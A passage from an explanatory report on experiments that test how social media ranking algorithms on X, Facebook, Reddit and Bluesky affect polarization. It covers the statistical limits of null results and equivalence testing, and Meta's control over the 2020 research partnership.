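Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts the algorithm leads people to follow. Participants who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative political activists, by 0.18 s.d. (0.05 to 0.32), but no more likely to follow liberal ones. Those who switched it off showed no significant change in the kinds of accounts they followed. People who follow an activist they found through the algorithm will keep getting that activist's posts after the algorithm is switched off.

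The browser extension allowed a more direct test because it saved what each person's chronological feed would have contained, whichever feed they were using. After people had switched the algorithm on and used it for seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off at that point would therefore not have restored their earlier feed.

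However, no one in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. One group switched it on and followed new accounts, and a different group switched it off and kept the accounts it already followed. The researchers infer from these two results that a person who did both would keep the new accounts and opinions. A cleaner test would switch the algorithm on for some weeks, switch it off again, and survey the same people a third time. The account data also cover only the 2,387 participants who shared their X usernames, of whom 556 began with the chronological feed. Even so, the proposed mechanism is specific enough to matter for interpreting the Meta results, which the next section discusses.

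The feeds differed in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say what moved opinions. Conservative posts rose modestly, from 14.6 percent of the chronological feed to 17.1 percent of the algorithmic one, and liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both. The share of posts from news organisations changed much more, falling from 26.7 to 11.3 percent, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 percent. The opinion shifts came mainly from Republicans and independents, even though the conservative share of their political posts rose by only about 2 points, compared with 4 for Democrats. Republicans and independents may have been readier to accept conservative posts, but the sample is too small to compare the parties reliably.

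The data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues, in comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain, that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which that summer happened to be conservative content. If he is right, the same code could push opinion the other way in another country or year.

### Re-ranking posts inside the browser

Switching users between two existing feeds tests only what the company already offers, but a browser extension lets researchers test their own ranking. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built such an extension for X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, and the replication data are public.

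The extension works in four steps:

1. When a participant opens the "For you" feed in Chrome or Edge, the extension intercepts the posts that X has sent and forwards them to the researchers' server.
2. A language model on the server picks out the political posts and checks each for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation.
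3. The server treats a post with at least four of these features as hostile and changes the order of the feed accordingly.
4. The participant's browser displays the new order, about three seconds later than usual when the feed first opens. Control participants have the same delay, so it can't explain a difference between groups.

The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and asked them to use X only in the browser. Participants qualified only if at least 5 percent of their feed was about politics or social issues. The researchers left the feeds unchanged for three days, then applied the treatment for seven. In all, 1,256 people completed the study. In one experiment, with 727 people, the server pushed hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, which cut exposure to them by 91 percent. In the other, with 529 people,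 it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23 percent.

The day after treatment ended, participants rated the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder (−4.79 to −0.17). Each result alone would be weak evidence because its interval nearly reaches zero. But the experiments had separate participants, and the effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. The effects differ by 4.59 degrees, a gap that would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand if hostile posts had no effect.

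Participants do not seem to have guessed the study's purpose. About three quarters noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. In surveys placed in the feed, people also reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts, but those differences had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the warmer feelings lasted beyond that survey. Removing an average of 85 posts a day had about the same effect as adding 11, possibly because both estimates are imprecise or because the posts themselves differed.

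### A longer test on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X together, from September 2024 to February 2025. It tested five ways of ranking or adding posts against the platforms' own feeds. Three came from a competition among researchers. One of these added news from 95 outlets with varied politics, and another favoured posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

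Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 s.d., including a 1.5-degree drop in the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one. Treated participants felt slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own. The largest reductions came from adding news (0.044 s.d.) and from promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones (0.042 s.d.). Stray and colleagues found no effect on news knowledge, even among people who received the extra news, or on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

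The estimate of 0.027 s.d. is significant at the 5 percent level, but polarization was one of ten registered outcomes. The estimate is also slightly smaller than the non-significant fall of 0.031 s.d. among people who left Facebook in 2020. On polarization, the independent and partnered research produced more similar estimates than their headlines suggest.

Keeping people in a six-month study was difficult. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the analysis includes the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered a survey. The first survey drew 16,823 responses, the one before the election 5,700, and the last, in January, 3,739. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, which matters because they would no longer be comparable if a new ranking had driven particular kinds of people away. The extension also could not alter mobile apps, where most social media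 use happens, so participants could see an edited feed on their computers and the ordinary one on their phones.

The study ran without the platforms' help, but a technology company was still involved. Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded two of the five treatments and supplied the software that scored their posts, and two of its employees are among the paper's many authors. Google owns none of the three platforms, so its relationship to the study differs from Meta's with the 2020 academics, but a reader would still want to know about it.

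### What each method can change

| Method | What researchers can change | What realism is lost | What a company can still shut off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paying users to change a setting | A choice between options the company offers | Little, though people know which option they have | The setting; it can also alter the algorithm mid-study |
| Extension that re-ranks posts | The order and selection of posts in a browser | Phone use stays unchanged, and only people willing to install it take part | The extension's access, since a redesign of the site can break it |
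| Extension that replaces content | The exact text, pictures, names and vote counts | People open pages chosen for them, and no real audience sees their replies | The page layout on which the extension depends |
| Researcher-built platform | Almost everything | Friends, history and reputation are missing, and sessions are short | Nothing on the platform being imitated, but the study may need an outside AI model or app store |
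| Custom feed on an open network | Ranking, interface or warning labels, for people who opt in | Users and posts are real, but the network is smaller and its users are unusual | Data access, and any part of the system that remains closed |

In re-ranking experiments, each participant sees different posts and the researchers do not control the wording, problems that a larger sample would not fix. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension that rewrites posts and comment threads as they appear in an older version of Reddit's site. Two participants can open the same address and read texts that differ in a single sentence. When they vote or comment, the extension records the action and stops it from reaching Reddit, so people outside the study never see the invented material. Researchers who post directly on a platform cannot offer that protection. Moderators of the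 Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, for example, reported that an unauthorised experiment had placed undisclosed AI-written comments in members' discussions.

Mao and colleagues tested whether the altered pages looked genuine by showing 219 people either real or replaced versions of two posts from a humour forum, and warning some of them that the content might have been changed. Ratings of how unusual the pages seemed did not differ significantly. But the test could rule out only differences of half a standard deviation or more, and the researchers had not fixed that limit in advance. The posts were also jokes, and a false claim about a politician might attract more suspicion. Similar tools could replace parts of an AI assistant's answers, as a later section discusses.

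Researchers have the most control when they build the platform themselves. For *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026), Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues recruited 2,282 American adults to test what the participants believed was a new social network. Participants downloaded an app and spent 15 minutes discussing energy and climate with six other accounts, all bots running on an OpenAI model. Some participants got instructions that encouraged curiosity. Others got these instructions and a modified app, which asked "What are you curious about?" instead of "What's on your mind?" and replaced the "Like" button with one marked "Thought-provoking". People in these groups asked more questions and wrote posts that were less toxic. Their intellectual humility, meaning their readiness to admit that they might be wrong, did not change significantly. A 15-minute discussion with strangers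 may change how people write without changing what they think. The experiment can't show whether months of discussion with friends would have a different effect.

On open networks, researchers can change the feed that real users see. Bluesky, a network similar to X, lets outsiders write ranking algorithms that any user can adopt. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment around the 2024 election, led by William Brady and published in *Nature*. The team randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to a chronological feed, a feed that promoted engaging posts, or a feed that limited the influence of very frequent and toxic posters.

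Compared with the chronological feed, the engaging one increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. Its users came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. A study that measured only party loyalty or opinions on policy would miss these effects on beliefs about other people. But the researchers built the engaging feed to imitate the ones on X and Meta's platforms, and Bluesky's users lean left, so the figures may not apply to either company's real algorithm.

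Condom-Tibau and colleagues call such studies open platform field experiments. Besides the feed, researchers can modify the app people use to read Bluesky or the labels attached to posts. A modified app can record what people scroll past and how long they read, which otherwise only the company would know. Recruitment is slower than on a closed platform because each participant has to choose the modified version, but that choice is also a natural time to ask for consent. The work takes considerable engineering skill, and spillover remains a problem because participants still talk to people outside their group. Bluesky also decides which data outsiders can collect and on what terms, and researchers can't experiment on the components it keeps closed.

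## When does a null result show that there is no effect?

Meta has cited its 2020 research to support its claim that Facebook does not polarize Americans, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The null results support that claim only if the experiments would probably have detected a polarizing effect had there been one. Critics doubt that they would have, and most of their reasons would apply equally to an experiment on an AI assistant.

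### A control group whose feed changed

Guess and colleagues compared chronological feeds with Facebook's own ranking, which Meta kept changing while the experiment ran. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 "break-glass" changes, temporary emergency measures meant to show people less news from untrustworthy sources, and that the original paper did not report them. The dates overlap as follows:

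- September 24, 2020: the feed experiments begin.
- September 29 to October 21: Meta changes the feed's algorithm on at least five dates, which *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists.
- Around the start of November: Meta introduces the emergency measures, according to University College Dublin's *New eLetter in Science questions Meta-funded study* (2024). The election is on November 3.
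- December 23: the feed experiments end.
- March 2021: Meta goes back to its earlier ranking.

Meta has not published the exact timing of most of the 63 changes, so outsiders can't tell how many of the October changes were among them.

Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the measures using a separate Meta dataset of how often people viewed links on Facebook. They classified more than a thousand news outlets by trustworthiness, using accuracy ratings from the site Media Bias/Fact Check. The untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after the election. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may account for much of that gap.

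A rough calculation suggests that the measures explain between a fifth and a half of the gap. It assumes that they cut the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24 percent and did nothing to the chronological feed. If the cut began on November 3, it covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days and averaged about 13 percent over the whole experiment. Without it, the algorithmic feed would still have contained 32 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed (0.591 / 0.87 = 0.68). If the cut applied from the first day, the figure would be 22 percent. The two teams also measured different things. Guess and colleagues counted all posts from repeat sources of misinformation, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to badly rated outlets. A surge of false claims about the election may also have hidden part of the fall in untrustworthy content.

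*Science*, which had published the original study, printed the criticism in September 2024. In their reply, the original researchers agreed that readers should not extend the result to algorithms from other periods, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They added that their paper had already allowed for this, and they stood by its broader conclusions. In an accompanying editorial, *Context matters in social media*, Thorp and Vinson (2024) wrote that research on social media is complicated and needs more attention. Holden Thorp, the journal's editor in chief, told the Wall Street Journal that no correction was warranted. *Science* nevertheless published a correction to Guess and colleagues' paper on December 6, 2024.

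People involved also disagree about what the academics knew. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told Thorp that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

The dispute is mainly about what people saw and bears less directly on the null result for attitudes. If the emergency measures made the algorithm unusually mild, leaving it changed what people saw less than it would have in an ordinary month, and the experiment may understate the ordinary algorithm's effect. However, another of the 2020 experiments cut untrustworthy content by about 70 percent and found no measurable effect on attitudes, so a 24 percent change is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. But that experiment ran in the same election season, when the control group's feed was also cleaner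 than usual. The criticism applies less to the deactivation experiment, because its treatment ended at the election, before most of the decline that Bagchi and colleagues measured.

Preregistration would not have prevented the problem, because it binds the researchers and leaves the company free to change the product. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could alter its algorithm to look better if it knew researchers were studying it. They offer no evidence that Meta did so in 2020, and Meta had an obvious other reason to change its algorithm after a contested election.

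### Weeks away after years of use

Most of the 2020 experiments were withdrawal experiments, which take away something that participants already have. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that this design is likely to miss harm. They expect polarization and extremism to build up over years of use, and see little reason for them to disappear within a few weeks of a person leaving a platform.

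A simple model gives a sense of the size of the problem. Suppose a platform pushes an attitude in one direction at a steady rate, and that the accumulated influence fades over time, halving every two years if the person stops using the platform. Let *B* be the accumulated influence in standard deviations, *a* the push per year and λ the rate of fading. Then

d*B*/d*t* = *a* − λ*B*, where λ = ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per year.

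After many years of use, the push and the fading balance, and *B* settles at *a*/λ. Suppose this lasting effect is 0.20 s.d. A large experiment could easily detect it if it could compare users with otherwise identical people who had never joined. If a user leaves for *t* years, the share of the influence that remains is 2^(−*t*/2). After six weeks (0.115 years), 96.1 percent remains and 3.9 percent has gone, so an experiment in which users leave for six weeks would find an effect of 0.20 × 0.039, or about 0.008 s.d.

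A study would need about 245,000 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.008 s.d., using the earlier formula for the minimum detectable effect. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would lower that number, but a study the size of Meta's would still almost certainly return a null result. This conclusion depends heavily on the two-year half-life, which is only an assumption.

| Half-life of the influence | Effect visible after 6 weeks away | Effect visible after 3 months away |
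| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 0.197 s.d. | 0.200 s.d. |
| 1 month | 0.123 s.d. | 0.175 s.d. |
| 6 months | 0.029 s.d. | 0.058 s.d. |
| 2 years | 0.008 s.d. | 0.017 s.d. |

*Each row assumes a lasting effect of 0.20 s.d. and complete withdrawal.*

Running the model backwards also shows which lasting effects a published interval excludes. In the deactivation experiment, the interval excluded reductions in affective polarization of more than 0.062 s.d. among people who left Facebook for five weeks longer than the control group. If the half-life is one month, this limit rules out a lasting effect above about 0.11 s.d. If the half-life is two years, it rules out only effects above 1.9 s.d., and nobody had proposed effects that large.

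A short experiment therefore can't rule out a large long-run effect, because someone can always assume that the influence has a long enough half-life. That argument becomes testable only when researchers measure how fast the influence fades, for example by surveying people several times after they leave. Allcott and colleagues also cite an earlier, much smaller experiment that Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two other economists ran before the 2018 midterm elections. People who left Facebook for a few weeks became less polarized on issues by 0.10 standard deviations.

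The model also implies that an onset experiment, which gives a product to people who were not using it, would show as small an effect as a withdrawal experiment of the same length. Someone who has never used the platform starts with *B* at zero, and after six weeks of use has accumulated 3.9 percent of the lasting 0.20 s.d., the same 0.008 s.d. If influence simply accumulates and fades, the 2020 experiments were weak because they were short, and reversing their direction would not help.

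Slow accumulation therefore can't explain the X experiment, in which switching the algorithm on moved opinions and switching it off did not. This asymmetry requires something that persists after the algorithm is switched off, and the researchers suggest that it is the accounts people keep following. In the model, switching the algorithm off would then leave most of the push *a* in place. If the retained accounts maintained 90 percent of *a*, switching off would undo only a tenth of what switching on had done in the same time. For the X result, that would be 0.012 s.d., well within the error of the estimate.

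The size of the X effect is also hard to reconcile with a two-year half-life. At that rate, a shift of 0.124 s.d. in seven weeks would imply a long-run effect of 2.7 s.d. Even if chance inflated the estimate, opinions about that summer's news must have responded much faster than the model assumes. Party loyalty may respond more slowly, so a single half-life is unlikely to fit both.

### The vote for Trump and the correction for many tests

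The deactivation experiment's estimate for votes, a shift of 0.026 away from Trump, had a P value of 0.015, which most journals would accept as significant. After correction for the number of tests, it had a q value of 0.076. A q value is the lowest false discovery rate at which a result would still count as a finding. Allcott and colleagues had registered a limit of 0.05, so they reported only that Facebook "may have" affected votes.

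Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that research involving Meta has held harms to a stricter standard than benefits. They cite an internal Meta study of well-being that used a P value threshold of 0.1, and studies of voter turnout that used the usual 0.05 with no such correction. They argue that the result on Trump votes would have counted, by either standard, as evidence that the platform changes how people vote. They describe the effect as a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Trump, but the original paper was more precise. Allcott and colleagues wrote that an effect of 0.026 would result if 2.6 percent of Trump voters stayed at home, or if 1.3 percent of them switched to Biden. They estimated that Trump's share of the two-party vote in their sample changed by 1.16 percentage points.

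The argument for correcting is that the risk of false positives was considerable. The deactivation study tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms, making 16 tests. If neither platform affected any outcome and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95^16, or 56 percent. The chance of at least one as low as 0.015 would be 21 percent. The team also applied its registered rule to all the outcomes, including knowledge, where a significant result could have made Meta look good.

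Other evidence in the paper is mixed. About 20 percent of the control group voted differently from how they had said they would, so some votes could still be changed. Several related measures, including turnout in each party and votes in state elections, moved in the direction expected if Facebook had helped Trump, though none significantly. The result also held under worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out. But leaving Facebook barely changed people's opinion of Trump. Based on the usual relationship between opinion and vote, Allcott and colleagues would have expected a shift in votes of about 0.008, and at most 0.018, but they found 0.026. The true effect, if there is one, is probably smaller than the estimate.

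The correction was reasonable as a rule for announcing discoveries, but it does not turn the estimate into evidence of no effect. It does not change the interval, which runs from −0.046 to −0.005. The study was also too small to settle the matter. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.0105, which gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.029 even before correction. If leaving Facebook shifted votes by 0.026, a study of this size would miss the effect about three times in ten without a correction, and more often with one. According to a summary of his argument in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger holds that practices such as preregistration and correction for many tests fit badly with expensive experiments that nobody will repeat, and that here they favoured null results convenient for Meta.

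The finding still reached the public despite the threshold. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism research, opened its report on the paper with the possible effect on Trump's vote.

### What one person's absence cannot change

The roughly 5,400 people in the group that left Facebook still lived among its users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare them to a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. People in the group heard what their friends had read on Facebook, watched television programmes that picked up stories from it, and voted for candidates who campaigned on it.

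Suppose Facebook makes politicians angrier because angry posts spread further, and this raises hostility between the parties by 0.15 s.d. in everyone, users and non-users alike. Suppose also that using Facebook adds another 0.01 s.d. An experiment that randomises individuals would compare users, at 0.16, with non-users, at 0.15, and find an effect of 0.01. It would find the same 0.01 if the effect on everyone were zero or 0.50. A larger sample would estimate the 0.01 more precisely but still wouldn't measure the effect on everyone.

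An experiment in which only some people leave a platform can also overstate the effect of everyone leaving. In a 2020 experiment, people who left Facebook knew less about the news and did not make up for it elsewhere. If the whole country left, newspapers might regain lost readers and friends might pass on news by other means, so the loss of knowledge could be much smaller than in the experiment. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that removing Facebook altogether could change how people get information and what the media cover, which their design can't capture.

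In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger asks what such studies are for if they do not permit inferences about society. This is a fair question for anyone who cites them as evidence that social media has not polarised the country. But the effect on individuals is still worth knowing, for instance to someone deciding whether to leave social media. A possible effect on society as a whole needs its own evidence. Researchers can look for part of it by randomising whole towns or friendship groups, so that people are treated along with their neighbours or friends. This design would still miss effects that pass through national politics, because those reach every town, including the ones in the control group.

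### Products that change faster than the research

Munger admires how well the experiments were done but doubts that anyone can use the results. Researchers normally repeat a study to learn whether its findings hold in other places and years. He thinks they can't repeat this one, because Meta is unlikely to agree to another such project and the platforms of 2020 no longer exist. The team tested chronological feeds on Instagram before the summer of 2021, when, he notes, Instagram responded to TikTok by making its feed far more algorithmic. He argues that the paper was already a historical study when it came out in 2023.

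Two results suggest that effects vary over time. The 2018 deactivation experiment reduced issue polarization by 0.10 s.d., while the 2020 experiment excludes a change of more than 0.04 s.d. Allcott and colleagues suggest that losing one source of political information may matter less during a presidential election, when there are many others, or that the two studies asked about issues that responded differently. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses records of who retweeted whom to simulate switching users to a chronological feed. The simulated switch increased engagement in about a third of the months and reduced it in the others. A simulation is weaker evidence than an experiment, but if this one is roughly right, whether an experiment finds an increase or a decrease could depend on the month in which it is run.

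Some findings may stay valid longer than others. Estimates for affective polarization were similar when people left Facebook in 2020 and in the browser-extension study of three platforms four years later, which is as close to replication as a changing product allows. Results about a particular feed, such as how much misinformation it carries compared with another, depend on a company's latest decisions and probably become outdated much sooner.

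Munger also objects to the deactivation paper's closing claim that the study can "inform and constrain" the debate about social media and democracy. He asks what people could say before the study that they can't say now. Allcott and colleagues wrote that the results should inform readers' prior beliefs, and Munger replies that nobody has worked out how much they should.

The estimate for affective polarization is −0.031 s.d., with a standard error of about 0.016. Assuming normally distributed errors, this estimate is about 2,000 times as likely if the true effect is zero as if it is −0.10. A reader who had thought those two values equally plausible should now almost rule out −0.10. But the same estimate is about seven times as likely if the true effect is −0.03 as if it is zero. The paper correctly reports the result as not significant, but the result is still strong evidence against a large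 effect and mild evidence for a small one.

### Testing for the absence of an effect

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no effect and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. A small or careless study will usually fail to contradict it, so "not significant" is an easy result to obtain. Equivalence testing instead assumes that the effect is large enough to matter, and the researchers must collect enough data to reject that assumption.

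The procedure has three steps:

1. Before seeing the data, the researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, Δ.
2. They run two one-sided tests, each at the 5 percent level. One asks whether the data reject effects of −Δ or below, and the other whether they reject effects of +Δ or above.
3. If both tests reject, the researchers conclude that the effect is smaller than Δ in either direction. This happens exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

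For affective polarization among people who left Facebook, the 90 percent interval runs from about −0.057 to −0.005. With Δ at 0.10 s.d., the result passes easily. With Δ at 0.05, it fails, because a fall of 0.05 is still compatible with the data. The interval also excludes zero, which shows that an effect can be too small to matter and still be real. (The paper's correction for multiple tests is a reason not to lean on that here.)

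The result of the test then depends on Δ, and no statistical rule supplies its value. One benchmark is the long-run growth of affective polarization in the United States, about 0.021 s.d. a year. If an effect as large as one year of that growth matters, the deactivation experiment could not have passed the test, because even an estimate of exactly zero would have had a 90 percent interval reaching 0.026 s.d. in each direction. For votes, Δ should arguably be smaller still, since a shift of one percentage point can decide a close election. Researchers who choose Δ after seeing the results can pick whichever value gives the answer they want, so it belongs in the registered plan.

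The 2020 teams did not set such limits in advance, but their 95 percent intervals show which effect sizes the null results rule out. These intervals are slightly stricter than an equivalence test requires.

| Treatment | Outcome | Effects ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving Facebook, 5 weeks longer than the control group | Affective polarization | A fall of more than 0.062 s.d., or any rise |
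| | Issue polarization, perceived legitimacy of the election | A change of more than 0.04 s.d. |
| | Favourability towards Trump | A fall of more than 0.030 s.d. or a rise of more than 0.005 |
| | Vote, from −1 (Biden) to 1 (Trump) | A shift away from Trump of more than 0.046, or any shift towards him |
| Leaving Instagram, same period | Favourability towards Trump | A fall of more than 0.014 s.d. or a rise of more than 0.021 |
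| | Vote, same scale | A shift away from Trump of more than 0.012, or towards him of more than 0.034 |
| No political ads, 6 weeks | Knowledge, polarization, participation, perceived legitimacy | A change of more than 0.043 s.d. |
| Fewer like-minded posts, 3 months | Eight political attitudes | A change of 0.12 s.d. or more |

With Δ at 0.10 s.d., leaving Facebook and removing political ads both pass the test on polarization and on the perceived legitimacy of the election. The experiment with like-minded posts fails on at least one of its eight attitudes, for which the interval reaches 0.111. The null results therefore rule out that a few weeks of Facebook in the autumn of 2020 made its users much more or less partisan, at least among people willing to take part. They do not rule out a fall in affective polarization equal in size to almost three years of the national trend, or a shift in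 votes that could change the result of a close election.

Tightening these limits requires a much larger sample. For an equivalence test to have an 80 percent chance of passing when the true effect is zero, each group needs about 2 × (2.93/Δ)² people, slightly more than a study needs to detect an effect of size Δ. (The 2.93 is the sum of 1.645, for the one-sided tests, and 1.28, for the chance of passing both.) That is about 6,900 people per group when Δ is 0.05 s.d., and about 43,000 when Δ is 0.02, roughly one year of the polarization trend. In the second case, each group would need to be larger than the entire Facebook sample in the advertising experiment.

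## Who controlled the platform partnerships, and how independent was the research?

Critics also object that Meta had too much influence over what the 2020 experiments could find, because it ran them on its own platforms and prepared the data that the academics analysed. A larger sample would not have answered this objection. Whether the critics are right depends on which decisions Meta made and which the academics made. The terms they worked under grew out of a decade of earlier arrangements.

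### From the voting reminder to Social Science One

On the day of the 2010 midterm elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote, with a button to say they had voted and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. One much smaller group saw the reminder without the pictures, and another saw no reminder. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and at Facebook matched millions of users to voting records. In a 2012 *Nature* paper, they estimated that the message had produced about 340,000 extra votes, most of them through its influence on people's friends.

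Academics could take part in such a study only if Facebook accepted them, and nobody outside the company could repeat it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that journals have often published companies' experiments on users without requiring ethics board approval. University researchers need that approval, so they may be unable to repeat these experiments even when they have the means.

In 2018 the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used data taken from millions of Facebook profiles. Facebook restricted outsiders' tools for collecting data and announced a new arrangement for academics that April. Facebook (2018) promised that scholars would set the research agenda, invite proposals and organise peer review, and that the company would have no right to review or approve findings before publication. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford ran the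 scheme under the name Social Science One.

Its main dataset, on how people viewed and shared web links, took almost two years to arrive. By the summer of 2020, King and Persily had approved more than 100 scholars in 17 teams to use it. Facebook had added random noise to the counts to protect users' identities, so the scheme's statisticians had to develop new methods of analysis.

Researchers had already written several papers using data from Facebook when they learned that part of it was missing nearly half of American users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the missing people as users with identified political preferences. Press reports from September 2021 said the opposite, that Facebook had left out users whose politics it could not detect. If the press reports were right, the data overrepresented politically active people and would have led researchers to overestimate Americans' engagement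 with political news. Bak-Coleman and colleagues saw no indication that the error was intentional, but they point out that researchers had no other records to check the company's data against.

### The terms of the 2020 partnership

The 2020 project grew out of Social Science One. Facebook (2020) stated that it had not selected the academics. King and Persily chose the two leaders, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who already chaired Social Science One committees. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*, King and Persily recommended the pair to the company, and nearly every fellow member they then approached agreed. Academics therefore made the choices, but they chose from a pool that Facebook's earlier scheme had brought together.

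Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent observer, told Hendrix (2023) in the interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* that one could argue Meta had vetted these people in advance. He also said that some of them were longtime critics of the company.

The table combines the terms that Facebook announced, Wagner's account, and the statement that Allcott and colleagues printed with their advertising study.

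| Decision | What the academics controlled | What Meta controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions and designs | Designed the studies with Meta; had the final say on registered analysis plans | Could refuse on privacy or legal grounds; refused to build new features |
| Money | Took no pay from Meta; universities and foundations covered extras such as research assistants | Paid for recruitment, participants and data collection |
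| Raw data | Reviewed and approved the code that processed the data; had no access to users' raw records | Held the platform records and wrote the processing code |
| Analysis | Analysed processed data; had the final say on methods | Also analysed the data |
| Writing | Wrote the papers; lead authors controlled the text | Commented on drafts |
| Publication | Decided what to publish | Had no veto; could review papers and remove confidential or personal information |

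Meta's right to review papers was a step back from 2018, when Facebook had promised to have no such right. It was much weaker than a veto, and no one has reported that Meta used it to remove a finding.

Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to raw data, Wagner told Hendrix. The 2020 academics refused Meta's money because they wanted no financial stake in the company, and this limited their access. They could check code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, but they could not load the raw records onto their own computers. An academic checking code this way can find a mistake in how it counts posts, but can't easily discover that some posts never reached the file.

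Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Meta had to approve every experimental design, while Allcott and colleagues write that the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan. These accounts are compatible because the academics could decide how to analyse an experiment but could not run one that Meta declined to build. Some of them wanted to invent features that might reduce polarization or help people recognise true claims, but according to Wagner, Meta refused. The experiments that went ahead removed or reordered things that Facebook and Instagram already showed people.

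### What the independent observer found

Facebook invited Wagner to observe the project and publish his assessment. He attended 350 online meetings and two days of in-person meetings, totaling more than 500 hours, and conducted 41 interviews. He also read emails, drafts, journal reviews and the project's governing documents. His report, "Independence by permission", appeared in *Science* in July 2023 alongside the first papers.

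Wagner judged the studies rigorous, carefully checked, ethical and trustworthy. He thought the academics could never have done this research without Meta. The academics often disagreed with Meta's researchers about methods, sometimes accepted their advice, and made the final choice themselves. Meta employees outside the research team were not supposed to see results until shortly before publication.

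Wagner also concluded that the project should not be a model for future collaborations, because Meta had granted the researchers' independence and set its limits. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reported the same warning from people involved in the project. In the interview with Hendrix, Wagner gave two examples of the limits Meta set.

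One team wanted data on who was connected to whom, but Meta would not provide it for individual users. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, an academic said it was a pity they had not had network data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used it. When the academic objected that Meta had refused, the researcher explained that another team on the project was using different kinds of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a failure to be forthcoming. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer more.

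The other example is the order of publication. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first, and they told Wagner they expected those papers to show the smallest effects. Their practical reason was a good one, since experiments were quicker to analyse and more likely to interest leading journals, and the academics agreed. But the teams could have started with a paper broadly describing what circulated on Facebook. Its lead author was an assistant professor who needed the paper for tenure. Because of the order they chose, the public first heard about the project through a set of mostly null results.

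Wagner's praise is strong evidence about the work he could watch, including the choice of methods and the drafting of papers, but weaker evidence about what Meta kept to itself. For example, the teams hardly discussed the emergency changes to the feed.

Wagner also doubted that academics elsewhere could afford the same safeguards. The American team could do without Meta's money because its members had other funds to pay for assistants and their own public relations firm.

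### Meta's account of the results and the authors'

Under the terms, the academics controlled the papers, but Meta could describe them as it liked. In July 2023, Clegg wrote that the experiments supported earlier research, which had found little sign that the main features of Facebook and Instagram "alone" make partisans more hostile to each other, or that these features do much to change people's political views and behaviour. The word "alone" makes the claim about polarization easy to defend but not very informative. Wagner told Hendrix that he knew of no serious researcher who blamed social media alone.

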